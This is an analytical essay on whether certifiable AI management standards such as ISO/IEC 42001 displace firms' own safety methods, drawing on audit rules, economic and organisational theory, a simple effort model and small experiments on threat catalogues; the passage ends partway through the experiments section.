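# Do standardized AI management frameworks crowd out safety innovation within firms?

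## What certifiable AI management frameworks require, and what crowding out would mean

An AI management framework is a set of requirements or recommendations for how an organisation manages its AI work, such as who is responsible, how it looks for risks, what it records and how it corrects mistakes. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard of this kind. Outside auditors can certify a company against it, as they have long certified factories for quality control or environmental management. Some AI developers already hold the certificate, and some laws refer to such frameworks.

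A standardized AI management framework would crowd out safety innovation if it displaced methods that firms would otherwise have developed themselves. Engineers who might have devised a new test for a dangerous fault could instead spend months preparing records for an auditor, or managers could stop looking for risks once they have the certificate. It is about as easy to imagine a framework encouraging in-house work. A firm with no method for assessing AI risk has to choose one before it can pass an audit, and a firm that must keep reviewing its risks may discover that its old tests no longer catch much. ISO/IEC 42001 does not prohibit firms from using their own methods, so any crowding out would have to happen indirectly, by using up time and money or by changing how much safety work people in the firm regard as enough.

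### How the standard works

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard. It sets out how an organisation must plan, document, check and improve its work, but not what results that work must achieve. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. A firm first determines whether it builds, sells or only uses AI systems, whose expectations it must consider, and what the management system will cover (clause 4). Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities (clause 5). The firm then plans how to deal with risks (clause 6), provides staff, skills and documentation (clause 7), and carries out the plan (clause 8). It monitors and audits itself, reports the results to top management (clause 9), and corrects what went wrong (clause 10). Practitioners call this loop plan-do-check-act. Danish Standards' page *ISO/IEC 42001* describes the purpose as managing risks and opportunities across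 an organisation rather than examining particular AI applications.

Clause 6 comes closest to a firm's own safety work. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, identifies three duties in it. In the risk assessment, the firm estimates how likely each risk is and how it would affect the firm, individuals and society, then compares these estimates with its risk criteria. In the impact assessment, the firm follows a formal, documented process to identify and address an AI system's effects on people and societies. In risk treatment, the firm chooses controls, which are any measures that maintain or change a risk, from written procedures to technical devices.

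Annex A of the standard contains a reference list of controls. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, counts 38 of them under nine objectives, covering areas such as AI policy, staff roles, data quality, testing, event logs and dealings with suppliers. A firm need not adopt them all. It draws up a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion or omission. ISO/IEC (2023), the two standards bodies that published the standard, note that a firm may also add its own controls. According to the introduction, the standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes", and a firm can combine accepted frameworks, other standards and its own experience to manage risk, data quality and the life cycle of its systems.

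ISO/IEC 42001 still supplies a good deal of ready-made material. Clauses 4 to 10 take up about twelve pages, while Annex B, which gives guidance on implementing the Annex A controls, takes up about twenty-five. Annex C adds a catalogue of possible objectives and sources of risk. A firm in a hurry can copy its answers from these annexes. If the standard acts as a template for the content of safety work, and not only for its paperwork, it probably does so through them.

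As of December 2026, the standard still appears to be in its first edition. European and national bodies have reissued it with 2026 in the title to mark their adoption of the same text, not a revision. Intertek Inform's catalogue entry for the Swedish edition of March, *SS-EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), lists it as identical to the 2023 standard. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, says its August edition is based on the 2023 text. Neither entry mentions an amendment.

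### The sequence of audits

In certification, an outside auditor confirms that an organisation's management system meets a standard. The auditors follow general rules, ISO/IEC 17021-1. *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a set of slides from IAS, a body that accredits certifiers, lists the steps. The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors review the firm's documents and judge whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they visit, interview staff, watch the work and read records to check whether the firm does what its documents describe. They examine samples, and their report must include a disclaimer saying so. People who took no part in the audit then decide on the certificate. Before that decision, the firm must have closed every major nonconformity, or failure to meet a requirement, and have a plan for the minor ones.

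The certificate normally lasts three years. Surveillance audits take place at least once each calendar year, with the first within twelve months of the certification decision. A recertification audit in the third year starts the cycle again.

Since July 2025 a further standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has added requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. ISO (2025) justifies them by saying that auditors need specialised knowledge to assess how a firm handles ethics, data quality, risk and transparency in AI. The standard covers auditors' technical competence, conflicts of interest and the calculation of audit time, among other matters (ISO/IEC, 2025). Auditors' competence could also affect innovation. An auditor must understand a test that a firm designed itself before judging whether the firm applies it as described, and a firm that doubts the auditor will understand its test may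 prefer a familiar method.

Auditors must not suggest the cause of a nonconformity or its solution. The firm has to find both, which works against the spread of templates. However, auditors may record opportunities for improvement, and the firm can still hire a consultant who supplies ready-made documents.

### What the auditor checks and what the firm decides

Suppose a firm of 120 people, called Larkfield, sells software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. Larkfield is invented, but the division of labour in the table follows from the standard and the audit rules.

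| Subject | What the auditor can check | What Larkfield decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A written boundary for the management system | Which products and teams fall inside it |
| Risk criteria | Written criteria, and records that compare results with them | How large a risk is too large |
| Impact assessment | A documented process for addressing effects on applicants | Whom to consult and what evidence to gather |
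| Controls | A statement of applicability with reasons | Which controls to use, and whether to invent others |
| Testing | Records that the planned tests took place | The test methods, the data and the pass mark |
| Correction | An analysis of causes, and evidence of the repair | The repair itself |

Suppose Larkfield decides that a gap of more than ten percentage points between the shortlisting rates of men and women is unacceptable. The auditor can ask to see this criterion, the test results, and the minutes of the meeting where somebody acted on a bad result. ISO/IEC 42001 contains no figure that would let the auditor require five points instead of ten. A guide by the vendor Speeki likewise leaves the firm to define its risk criteria, meaning its appetite and tolerance for harm. Larkfield can also choose its test method. It could use a bought-in tool to compare shortlisting rates in past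 applications, or write pairs of applications that differ only in the name and check whether the ranking changes, and either method could pass the audit.

Auditors must judge whether the management system is effective, but they judge it against the firm's own objectives, so a firm with modest aims can have an effective system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) states that a certificate attests to a documented and audited process for finding and treating AI risks, but does not show that any particular AI system is safe, lawful or fair.

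Auditors check a firm against its own documented processes as well as the text of the standard. If Larkfield's procedures say it will run the paired-application test before every release, and it then skips the test, the auditor can record a nonconformity even though no clause mentions paired applications. This makes a firm somewhat less likely to drop a method it invented once it has adopted it. It also gives the firm a reason to commit to little in writing, and to keep an untried method out of the official procedures until it is sure the method works.

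*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) examines how far conformity and assurance can diverge. The researchers broke clauses 4 to 10 into 159 audit questions and applied them to an invented company with a fleet of autonomous vehicles. For each question, they recorded whether the company conformed and separately scored the maturity of the practice behind the answer, for instance whether anyone monitored it. The company conformed on 89.9% of the items, but only 34.3% of those conforming items reached the high-assurance category, a share that ranged from 22.4% to 46.2% when the researchers changed the definition. Because they invented the fleet and designed the scale, these percentages are not an estimate for real companies. They do show that a firm could satisfy most of the requirements and still have most of its improvement ahead of it, so certification still leaves room for better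 internal methods.

### Frameworks without a certificate, and standards that fix a result

The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers many of the same topics but does not require audits. NIST released it in January 2023 as voluntary guidance, with no certification. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. As Dhiman recounts, NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024, with twelve areas of risk and more than two hundred suggested actions, and was revising the base framework in mid-2026.

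NIST has also compared its framework, item by item, with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The overlap is large, and the NIST framework also lets the organisation decide how much risk to tolerate and which metrics to use. One NIST item, which comes close to a request for new methods, recommends that organisations consider ways to track risks that are hard to assess with current techniques or have no metric yet. NIST pairs this item with ISO/IEC 42001's clause on continual improvement and its controls on monitoring and event logs. The match is loose because ISO/IEC define continual improvement as recurring activity to enhance performance. A firm can meet that definition for years by running its existing checks faster and more often, without developing metrics for the risks it cannot yet measure.

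The NIST framework is a useful comparison because it has no certificate. If audits crowd out safety innovation by taking up safety staff's time, firms that follow only the NIST framework should show less crowding out than certified firms. If the cause is ready-made lists that narrow what people look for, both groups should show about the same amount.

Technical standards set requirements for the product rather than the organisation. Surve and colleagues point out that in industrial control systems, the IEC 62443 series covers system architecture, component requirements and security levels, while a management system standard covers governance. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) similarly contrasts ISO/IEC 42001 with an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, whose detailed criteria concern technical properties such as reliability and fairness.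 *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI systems, states that ISO/IEC 42001 does not govern "what a model does when tested". A technical standard for Larkfield's product might cap the gap in shortlisting rates at five points. The firm could no longer choose its own target, but it would be free to find the cheapest way to meet the one it was given. If the standard also prescribed the test, a firm with a better test would have to run both.

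Most of the evidence on crowding out concerns three older management system standards. ISO 9001 covers quality, a firm's ability to consistently deliver what its customers and the law require. ISO 14001 covers the environmental effects of a firm's activities, and ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, the protection of data against disclosure, corruption and loss. EVS, the Estonian standards body, names all three as models for the structure of ISO/IEC 42001, and *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, a page by the American standards institute ANSI, lists them among the standards that certifiers audit under the same general rules. The burden of preparing for audits should therefore carry over to AI reasonably well. The older standards' effects on the content of the work are a less certain guide to AI safety, because methods for testing AI are still immature, whereas factories had mature methods for counting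 defects long before certification.

### What would count as crowding out

An internal risk method is a firm's own way of finding, measuring, reducing or deciding about risk. Larkfield's paired-application test is one, and so is a rule that stops a release when the test fails. Safety innovation means developing and using internal risk methods that are new to the firm or the field. Crowding out means that a firm does less safety innovation, or less useful safety innovation, than it would have done without the standard.

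That definition covers three kinds of change, which can go in different directions. First, the amount of innovation may change. Larkfield might try out four new methods a year instead of six. Second, the innovation may become more or less novel, even if the amount stays the same. Organisation theorists distinguish exploitation, which refines what a firm already knows, from exploration, which seeks knowledge that is new to the firm. Before certification, two of Larkfield's six changes a year might have been tests of a kind nobody in the firm had tried. Afterwards, all six might be changes to existing checks. Third, the work may improve safety by more or less than before. Six small repairs to a neglected process could protect more applicants than two ingenious experiments that produced nothing useful.

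Evidence that certified firms explore less would not by itself show that they are less safe, nor would fewer accidents show that they innovate more. The right balance between exploration and refinement also depends on the risk. Refinement may be most of what a firm needs for a well-understood hazard. But if no existing test detects a hazard, exploring less could be harmful even while every measured indicator improves.

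### The missing counterfactual, and the proxies

Whether a standard crowds out innovation depends on what the same firm would have done in the same years without it, which nobody observes. Suppose Larkfield developed five new methods in the year before certification and three in the year after, while a similar firm without a certificate went from five to two because investors had cut budgets across the industry. If Larkfield would also have dropped to two without the standard, then the standard added one method, even though Larkfield's total fell by two.

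Because firms choose whether to seek a certificate, comparing certified firms with others can mislead. Firms with strong safety teams may seek one because certification is easy for them, which would make certified firms look innovative for reasons unrelated to the standard. Firms that have just had an embarrassing failure may seek one to reassure customers, which would make certified firms look less innovative. Comparing each firm with its own past removes fixed differences between firms, but it does not account for a change of management that brings in both a certificate and a new safety programme. Assigning the framework at random would solve the problem, which is practicable for a group of analysts working on an exercise but much less so for companies.

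Measurement is the other difficulty. Firms do not publish counts of their internal risk methods, so researchers have to use something else.

Patents are dated and public, so they can be compared over many years, but they mostly protect products and manufacturing processes. A firm has little reason to patent a rule for halting a release, and it may keep a new test secret or give it away. A change in patenting after certification is therefore evidence about a firm's inventiveness in general, and about its safety work only if the two rise and fall together. Research spending usually combines safety with product development. It also measures inputs rather than results, so a firm that finds a cheaper way to test will appear to be doing less.

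Counts of breaches and injuries come closer to what people care about, and they are relevant to the safety yield. They provide almost no evidence of novelty, since a firm can cut its breaches by adopting a safeguard that every competitor already has. They also depend on detection. A firm that starts looking harder for intrusions will find more of them, so its record will get worse in the same year its methods improve.

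Every certified firm has a statement of applicability. A researcher with access to successive versions could take a more direct measure by counting the controls the firm added on its own, noting when they appeared and tracking what happened to them. This would miss methods that never reached the official documents, but it would count internal risk methods themselves, which can't be done with patent records or breach registers.

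## Theory: why a standard might displace in-house risk methods or support them

ISO/IEC 42001 lets a firm choose its own tests, so a theory of crowding out has to explain why managers and engineers would use that freedom less once the firm is certified. Economists, psychologists and organisation theorists have offered several explanations, and others in those fields have given reasons to expect the opposite. Hardly any of them were writing about safety methods. Their subjects were factory routines, teachers' pay and pollution rules, so applying their arguments to Larkfield, the invented firm that ranks job applicants, takes some extrapolation.

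### Less variation

In the late 1990s, quality programmes such as ISO 9000, the family of standards that includes ISO 9001, were spreading through industry, and consultants recommended them to almost everybody. Benner and Tushman (2003) argued in *Exploitation, exploration, and process management* that such programmes help organisations in stable conditions but are inconsistent with "all but incremental innovation and change".

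In their argument, the programmes ask staff to map how the firm does its work, remove the steps that look wasteful, and then keep to the streamlined version. This makes the work more uniform, as intended. But a new method usually begins as a departure from the usual one, so a firm that has trained its staff to eliminate departures will produce fewer new methods. Measurement adds to the effect, because refining an existing process yields gains that managers can count within months, while a search for something new may yield nothing. Benner and Tushman (2015) recall in *Reflections on the 2013 Decade Award* that measurable successes in manufacturing led firms to extend the same practices to product development, where they needed variety more.

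Suppose two Larkfield engineers each ask for a month to work on a project. One wants to make it possible to compare shortlisting rates in one day instead of three. The other suspects that the software marks down people who have taken career breaks, and wants to work out how to test for this. A review that ranks proposals by expected improvement in existing indicators will rank the faster comparison first. After a few years of such reviews, Larkfield would have faster, more reliable versions of its original tests but no new ones.

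The argument only partly applies to risk work. Larkfield has good reason to run a given test the same way each time, because otherwise it can't compare this year's results with last year's. This uniformity is harmless as long as people still propose different tests. It would therefore be useful to count the methods a firm tries and abandons. If certified firms discard as many experimental tests as before, while their routine checks get faster, Benner and Tushman's mechanism is not operating in their safety teams.

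### Rewards for the hours an auditor can see

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employer can measure one part of a job but not another. Their leading example is a teacher whose pupils take standardised tests. If the school pays for test scores, the teacher works harder on the basic skills tested and has less time to encourage curiosity and creative thinking, which the test does not measure. When the two kinds of teaching compete for the same hours, the school may do best to pay a flat salary, even if it can measure test results accurately.

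They also showed that the reward for measured work should rise with B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂). B₁ is what the employer gains from a little more measured work, and B₂ is what it gains from a little more unmeasured work. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the employee's cost of effort, is how much unmeasured work the employee gives up for each additional unit of measured work. If the ratio is positive, the employer should reward measured work less than its value alone would suggest. If doing one task makes the other easier, the ratio is negative and the employer should reward measured work more than its value alone would suggest.

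Certification creates a similar imbalance. An auditor can check completed impact assessments, test records and minutes, but can't easily check time spent thinking about what the current tests miss. Managers who want the certificate will praise or fund the people who produce those documents.

A small model shows how this could work. Larkfield's safety team chooses weekly hours of auditable work, c, and of exploratory work, e, to maximise

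w·c + b·ln(e) − (c + e)²/(2k)

Here w is the money or approval the team gains from each auditable hour. b, set at 20, measures how much the team values exploration, and the logarithm makes each additional hour of exploration worth less than the one before. The last term is the strain of a long week, which grows faster than the hours worked. A larger k, set at 40 here, means the team can handle more work.

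The team adds hours until the cost of one more equals its value. An additional hour of either kind costs (c + e)/k, and an additional exploratory hour is worth b/e. With no reward for auditable work, the team only explores, and it stops at about 28 hours, where 20/e equals e/40. With w = 1, it works 40 hours in total, at which point another hour costs 1, and it explores for 20 of them, at which point another exploratory hour is worth 1. With w = 2, the same reasoning gives 80 hours in total, of which 10 are exploratory.

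| Case | Auditable hours | Exploratory hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| w = 1 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| w = 2 | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| w = 2, and auditable work makes exploration more valuable (b = 20 + c/3) | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| w = 2, with the team split into two equal halves | 40 | 20 | 60 |

At w = 2, the team works almost three times as many hours as it did without a reward, but explores for about a third as long. A manager who looked only at total safety hours would conclude that the certificate had been good for safety work. Hiring more people would not restore the lost exploration. If hiring doubles k to 80 while w stays at 2, the total rises to 160 hours, but the team still explores for only 10, because an eleventh hour of exploration would be worth less than the 2 it can earn by preparing records.

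In the fourth case, auditable work helps exploration. An engineer might see from test logs where the software behaves oddly, and so where to look next. Suppose each auditable hour adds one third to b, and the team takes b as given, so it does not plan its auditable work around this benefit. At w = 2, exploration then recovers from 10 hours to 20, still short of the original 28. It would exceed 28 only if each auditable hour added more than about 0.71 to b.

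The figures depend on the invented values and measure hours rather than discoveries. The model doesn't show that 28 hours is the right amount of exploration. If most of the exploration was hobby work, applicants may be better off with 10 hours of exploration and 70 hours of careful checking.

Researchers could use the timing of audits to test this argument. Auditors return at least once a year, so the reward for auditable work should peak in the months before each visit. Time sheets or code repositories should show exploratory work falling in those months and recovering afterwards. If exploratory work doesn't fall before audits, auditable work is probably not competing with it for the same hours.

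### Keeping exploration in a separate unit

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to divide the work into jobs by how easily the employer can measure it. One person does the measurable tasks for a strong reward, and another does the rest for a weaker one. The last row of the table applies this to Larkfield's team. Each half has a k of 20. The half that prepares for audits puts in 40 hours at w = 2. The half that explores puts in 20, since it has no reward for auditable work to distract it. Compared with the undivided team, exploration doubles and auditable work falls by 30 hours.

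Benner and Tushman reached much the same arrangement through organisation theory. In what they call an ambidextrous organisation, one unit explores while another refines, and senior managers connect the two. They reviewed the following decade of research and report that firms able to do both tend to perform better on a range of measures. They add that separation matters most early in a product's life, while exploratory work is still fragile. Once the firm accepts that work, people can do both in the same unit.

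ISO/IEC 42001 allows this because a firm decides what its management system covers. Larkfield could keep two engineers outside the system and let them test whatever they like. But their work would not protect applicants until someone added the successful tests to the release procedure, and an isolated unit may find it hard to persuade colleagues to do that. If firms with separate exploratory teams adopt no more new methods than other firms, separation has only shifted the obstacle from trying new methods to getting them adopted.

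### What a certificate tells staff and customers

The effort model holds the team's interest in exploration constant, but psychologists have long suspected that rewards and controls can reduce that interest, an effect known as motivation crowding. *Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000) surveyed the evidence for economists. In Frey and Jegen's account, people who experience an outside intervention as controlling lose some of their own motivation, because they feel less free to decide or less appreciated for their competence. People who experience it as supportive can gain motivation. In one of their examples, a violin teacher began giving gold stars for time spent practising, and a girl in the class lost interest in difficult new pieces and played easy ones she already knew.

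Like Larkfield's team, the girl moved from exploration to repetition, but the two mechanisms have different consequences once the reward ends. Suppose the audit regime lowers b, the team's own interest in exploring, from 20 to 12. At w = 1, the team then explores for 12 hours instead of 20. If Larkfield gives up its certificate and w returns to zero, the team goes back to only about 22 hours, compared with 28 if its interest had survived. Firms that let a certificate lapse could therefore help distinguish the two mechanisms. A full recovery would count against motivation crowding but would be compatible with Holmstrom and Milgrom.

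The laboratory evidence is disputed. Two reviews in the 1990s, based on almost the same set of experiments, concluded that the effect was largely a myth. Frey and Jegen side with a later analysis of 68 experiments by Deci, Koestner and Ryan, which found that tangible rewards reliably reduced people's motivation for tasks that interested them. Rewards did not have this effect on dull tasks, for which people had little motivation to lose. A more recent survey, *Theory and evidence in psychology and economics about motivation crowding out*, still describes the effect's practical relevance as controversial. Frey and Jegen would not be surprised to find no effect in competitive firms, since successful ones may have learned to use rewards supportively.

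Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, explain the loss of motivation without assuming that people dislike rewards. In their model, a manager knows something that the employee does not, such as how hard the task is or how able the employee seems. The employee tries to work out why the manager offered a reward or imposed a control. If managers mostly do so when they doubt the person or the task, the employee will take it as bad news and lose confidence. This requires the manager both to have such knowledge and to be more inclined to offer rewards in the bad cases. Otherwise rewards need not discourage anybody and can even encourage people.

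Safety engineers probably don't meet those conditions. They usually know more than their managers about how to test software, so they learn little about their own ability from a new procedure. They could still learn how much their managers trust them. If Larkfield's managers imposed a detailed checklist only on the safety team, the engineers might well conclude that the managers trust them less than other teams.

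Customers also draw conclusions from a certificate, but because it is pass or fail, it looks the same whether a firm barely met the standard or far exceeded it. Suppose employers used to ask Larkfield detailed questions about its tests before buying, and its paired-application test won it contracts. If they now ask only whether it is certified, that test no longer wins contracts, and Larkfield has less reason to develop another. A competitor with no tests, however, has to introduce some to get certified. Safety work across the industry would then cluster just above the standard's minimum.

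A pass mark also limits how much exploration auditable work displaces. Once the team has done enough to pass, it gains nothing from further records and can use its remaining hours for other work. In the effort model, the team still explores for 20 hours if passing takes 20 auditable hours, but for only 10 if passing takes 70. It therefore matters a good deal how many hours an audit really needs, and whether customers stop asking questions once a supplier is certified. If they still send certified suppliers long questionnaires, the certificate has not replaced the firm's own methods as a selling point.

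### Learning by writing procedures

Zollo and Winter, in *From Organizational Routines to Dynamic Capabilities*, treat documentation as a way of learning, whereas the arguments for displacement treat it mainly as a burden. People who do a job well often cannot explain why their approach works. To write a manual, they have to decide which action suits which situation and what result to expect, which exposes gaps and hidden assumptions. When colleagues apply the procedure in new settings, they produce new information, some of which prompts further ideas. On this view, refining what a firm already knows can support exploration as well as compete with it.

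Zollo and Winter argue that writing procedures down takes time and managers' attention, and makes the procedures harder to change. They compare how two companies learned to manage alliances with other firms. Hewlett-Packard built a database of its past alliances, required a written analysis of each, and condensed the lessons into a 400-page binder. Corning chose not to write its practices down and relied on experience and apprenticeship. Both appear to have succeeded, although Corning was more exposed to the loss of experienced staff.

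In *Deliberate Learning and the Evolution of Dynamic Capabilities*, Zollo and Winter expect writing to have its greatest relative advantage when a task is rare and varies from one occasion to the next. People forget what worked in a single similar case three years ago, and they easily draw the wrong lesson from a case that only looked similar. Many serious failures are rare and differ from one another in this way. If Larkfield once found that a change of file format made its software ignore half of every application, a written analysis might be the only thing that leads a new engineer to look for similar faults.

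Nearly all of this benefit depends on the firm doing the writing itself. A firm that copies its risk assessment from Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001, or buys a set of documents from a consultant, gets the documents without having to think them through. So the theory predicts more new methods in certified firms that wrote their own procedures than in firms that bought them. If both kinds of firm innovate equally, either people learn less from writing procedures than Zollo and Winter suppose, or they forget what they learned by the next audit.

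Adler and Borys (1996), in *Two Types of Bureaucracy*, call procedures enabling when they help employees master their tasks, and coercive when managers use them to extract effort and compliance. An enabling procedure gives the reasons for its rules, shows users how their task fits into the whole, and lets them deal with problems themselves. A coercive one is a list of duties that mainly helps a supervisor spot deviations.

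One of their examples of coercive procedures came from an organization that had just obtained ISO 9000 certification. Engineers wrote the procedures and handed them to workers, who had to sign them like contracts. The managers wanted an audit trail. The workers thought their superiors were protecting themselves, and they found covert ways around the rules. At the NUMMI car plant in California, which used Toyota's methods, procedures were at least as detailed, but workers timed their own tasks and wrote the methods together with their supervisors. When somebody departed from a method, the plant treated it as a sign that the person needed training or the method needed revision.

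Another firm in their study put the best document from any past project into its product development manual as a model for the next team. Design teams competed to get their work into the next edition. Larkfield could do the same with its tests, and the template would then give staff a reason to invent better ones.

Adler and Borys also cite a 1991 review by Damanpour that complicates the idea that rules stifle innovation. In manufacturing and in for-profit organisations, most studies found that firms with more formal procedures innovated more. The relationship was mostly negative in services and non-profit organisations, and for innovations of wider scope. An AI developer is a for-profit firm that often sells a service, so the review does not settle which pattern to expect. Correlations of this kind also cannot establish whether the procedures caused the innovation.

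An auditor will accept procedures whether engineers write and revise them or only sign them, so Adler and Borys's theory predicts widely varying effects of certification rather than one average effect. It would count against the theory if firms whose engineers write and revise the procedures produced no more new methods than firms whose engineers only sign them.

The Porter hypothesis comes from environmental policy. Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, argued that well-designed environmental rules can prompt innovations that recover part of the cost of compliance, and sometimes more than all of it. A firm that must account for its waste may notice that it is throwing away material it paid for. Managers have limited attention, and the rule directs it to a problem they had neglected. Similarly, a compulsory safety impact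 assessment might lead Larkfield to discover how often its software misreads foreign qualifications, and fixing this might also please its customers.

Palmer, Oates and Portney objected in the same year that a firm would hardly need a rule to make it do something already profitable. This objection is strongest against the claim that rules pay for themselves. For the question of crowding out, it is enough that a rule could lead a firm to develop new safety methods, even at a net cost.

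Porter and van der Linde favoured rules that set a required result and let industry choose the method. Under ISO/IEC 42001, Larkfield can keep its own limit of ten percentage points without inventing anything. The Porter mechanism should therefore be weaker under the standard than under a strict pollution limit. If firms' first impact assessments reveal almost no problems they did not already know about, the mechanism is probably not operating at all.

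### Certificates that leave daily work alone

All these arguments assume that a standard changes what people do, which *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives reasons to doubt. Organisations adopt formal structures partly because customers, regulators and investors regard them as signs of good management. Because these structures may not suit the work, managers keep them separate from it and employees go on much as before, which is called decoupling. Adler and Borys mention a similar, older idea, the "mock bureaucracy", in which managers and workers both ignore a rule, as happened with no-smoking rules in the 1950s.

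A decoupled certificate would do little to displace or support in-house risk methods. If the paperwork takes Larkfield's team 5 hours a week and affects nothing else, exploration in the effort model falls from 28 hours to about 26. The engineers learn nothing in return, because nobody uses the documents. Outsiders satisfied by a certificate may not ask what the engineers are doing, which could protect unusual work but could also protect a firm that does nothing about risk.

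Audits make complete decoupling difficult, though auditors check only a sample and can miss a good deal. Lasting changes in how certified firms test and release products, whether good or bad, would be evidence against decoupling. A finding of no average effect would be much harder to interpret, because it could result either from decoupling or from displacement in some firms offsetting learning in others.

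### Where the predictions differ

Comparing leaders with laggards is one way to tell the theories apart. If a pass mark makes buyers stop asking questions, leaders should cut back and laggards should catch up. In the effort model with a reward for every auditable hour, laggards instead lose most of the little exploration they had. A team that values exploration a quarter as much as Larkfield's (b = 5) drops from 14 hours to 5, while a team that values it four times as much (b = 80) explores for about 57 hours with or without a reward of 1. Porter's argument and Zollo and Winter's both suggest gains among laggards, who have the most undiscovered problems and the fewest written lessons. An average over all certified firms would hide these differences.

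Benner and Tushman expect most of the damage in turbulent fields, where refining existing methods is least adequate. Zollo and Winter are more optimistic about writing things down in such fields. They tentatively suggest that Hewlett-Packard's approach suits fast-moving industries, provided that a firm also keeps revising the way it learns. Both positions can be right if they are about different kinds of procedure. A rule to run the paired-application test before each release commits a firm to a method that may become obsolete, but a firm can change its methods and still follow a rule to search every quarter for a fault that no current test would catch. In a turbulent field, firms with the search rule should therefore do better than firms with only the testing rule. If the testing rule alone did no harm in such a field, Benner and Tushman's theory would be wrong for safety work.

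The theories disagree most about whether it matters that a standard is imposed from outside. Frey and Jegen's account implies that compulsion worsens crowding out, because people are more likely to feel controlled. Benner and Tushman (2015) cite research suggesting that early adopters of quality programmes adapted them to their own needs, while later adopters gave in to pressure and took a standardised, less useful version. Meyer and Rowan's theory suggests that pressure leads to more decoupling, and so to less effect of any kind. Porter's argument implies that compulsion helps, because firms that volunteer have probably already noticed the problem and outside pressure pushes the others to act.

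Compulsion also has an advantage in Bénabou and Tirole's model, for a different reason. When a large customer or a law requires the certificate, Larkfield's engineers have no reason to see it as their own managers' judgement of them. They should therefore stay more motivated than engineers at a firm whose managers chose the same controls freely. A comparison of compelled and voluntary adopters would have to separate the effect of compulsion from that of timing, because volunteers also tend to adopt earlier and so have had more years to learn.

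## Experiments: what ready-made threat lists do to risk analysis

Researchers can test whether ready-made threat lists narrow what analysts look for by giving a list to some analysts and not others. The experiments are small, and they measure the risks people write down in one sitting, not the methods firms invent for finding risks.

### Fifteen air traffic professionals

De Gramatica, Labunets, Massacci and colleagues came closest to a direct test in *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls* (2015). In May 2014 they recruited fifteen professionals from Italian air traffic management companies by offering free training in a risk assessment method. Each participant worked alone and had two days to apply the method to a plan to have controllers direct an airport's aircraft from another site, using cameras and sensors instead of the view from the tower window. The participants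 identified threats to this system and chose security controls against them.

Ten of the fifteen participants received a catalogue of threats and controls. Five used a specialised one from Eurocontrol, the European air navigation organisation, with 32 threats and 51 controls in 155 pages. The other five used a general one from the German Federal Office for Information Security, with 621 threats and 1,444 controls in about 2,500 pages. Four of the ten had security knowledge. The remaining five participants had no catalogue, and all of them had security knowledge.

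Outside experts graded the results from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). They rated work poor (2) if the threats were not specific to the remote tower, fair (3) if some related to it, and good (4) if they were specific to it. The researchers chose not to count threats, because anyone with a catalogue could have padded a list with irrelevant entries. Labunets's doctoral thesis, *Security Risk Assessment Methods* (2016), reports the average grades.

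| Group | People | Grade for threats | Grade for controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security expertise, with a catalogue | 6 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Security expertise, no catalogue | 5 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Security expertise, with a catalogue | 4 | 4.12 | 3.75 |

De Gramatica and colleagues concluded that non-experts with catalogues identified threats and controls of the same quality as security experts without them. Even if that is right, the quality was low, averaging between poor and fair in both groups. The experiment also had no group of non-experts working without a catalogue, so we can't tell how much the catalogues improved the non-experts' work.

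The difference was much larger among the security experts. Those with a catalogue scored more than a grade higher on threats than those without (p = 0.02) and almost a grade higher on controls (p = 0.03). This is the opposite of what one would expect if lists made experts stop thinking. But the two groups had only four and five people, so one or two unusually able participants could account for much of the gap.

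### Why "no difference" does not mean equal

The differences between non-experts with catalogues and security experts without them would not be very surprising if the two groups were really the same (p = 0.50 for threats and 0.40 for controls). With groups of six and five, however, a significance test can easily miss a large gap. A rough calculation from the averages and spreads of the threat grades gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.5 to +1.1 for the security experts' advantage, so the non-experts could have been half a grade better or more than a full grade worse.

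A claim of equality needs a different test, called an equivalence test. Researchers first choose a margin below which a gap is too small to matter, then check whether the data are strong enough to reject the assumption that the true gap is larger. Labunets set the margin at 0.7 of a grade, based on the typical spread of five-point ratings in 36 published samples. This margin is generous, covering most of the distance between poor and fair. Even so, the test gave p = 0.15 for threats and 0.12 for controls, so it could not rule out a larger gap. The experiment therefore established neither a difference nor equality. When the researchers returned to the data in 2023, they called this comparison inconclusive.

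An earlier experiment, reported in *Which Security Catalogue Is Better for Novices?* (Labunets, Paci and Massacci, 2015), included no experts. Its 18 participants were master's students who worked in pairs on the same remote tower, five pairs with the specialised Eurocontrol catalogue and four with the German one. Pairs using the specialised catalogue scored slightly higher on threats (3.33 against 3.08) and slightly lower on controls (3.27 against 3.58), but neither difference was significant. Equivalence tests supported treating the grades as equal, but only at the looser 10% level. The students nevertheless found the specialised catalogue more useful. A firm that chose its list by asking staff which one helped them most could therefore pick one that makes no difference to their results.

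The students got higher grades than most of the professionals, probably because the graders expected more from professionals. The grades are therefore not evidence that students with a catalogue do better than working specialists.

### A place to start or a final check

Labunets used focus groups with twenty air traffic specialists, who averaged 17.5 years of work experience, to build a theory of how people reuse security knowledge. An analyst has to find information, check it, and present it in terms that others understand. Novices use a catalogue mainly to find threats, while experts draw on their own knowledge for that and use the catalogue to check that they have missed nothing and to borrow its vocabulary.

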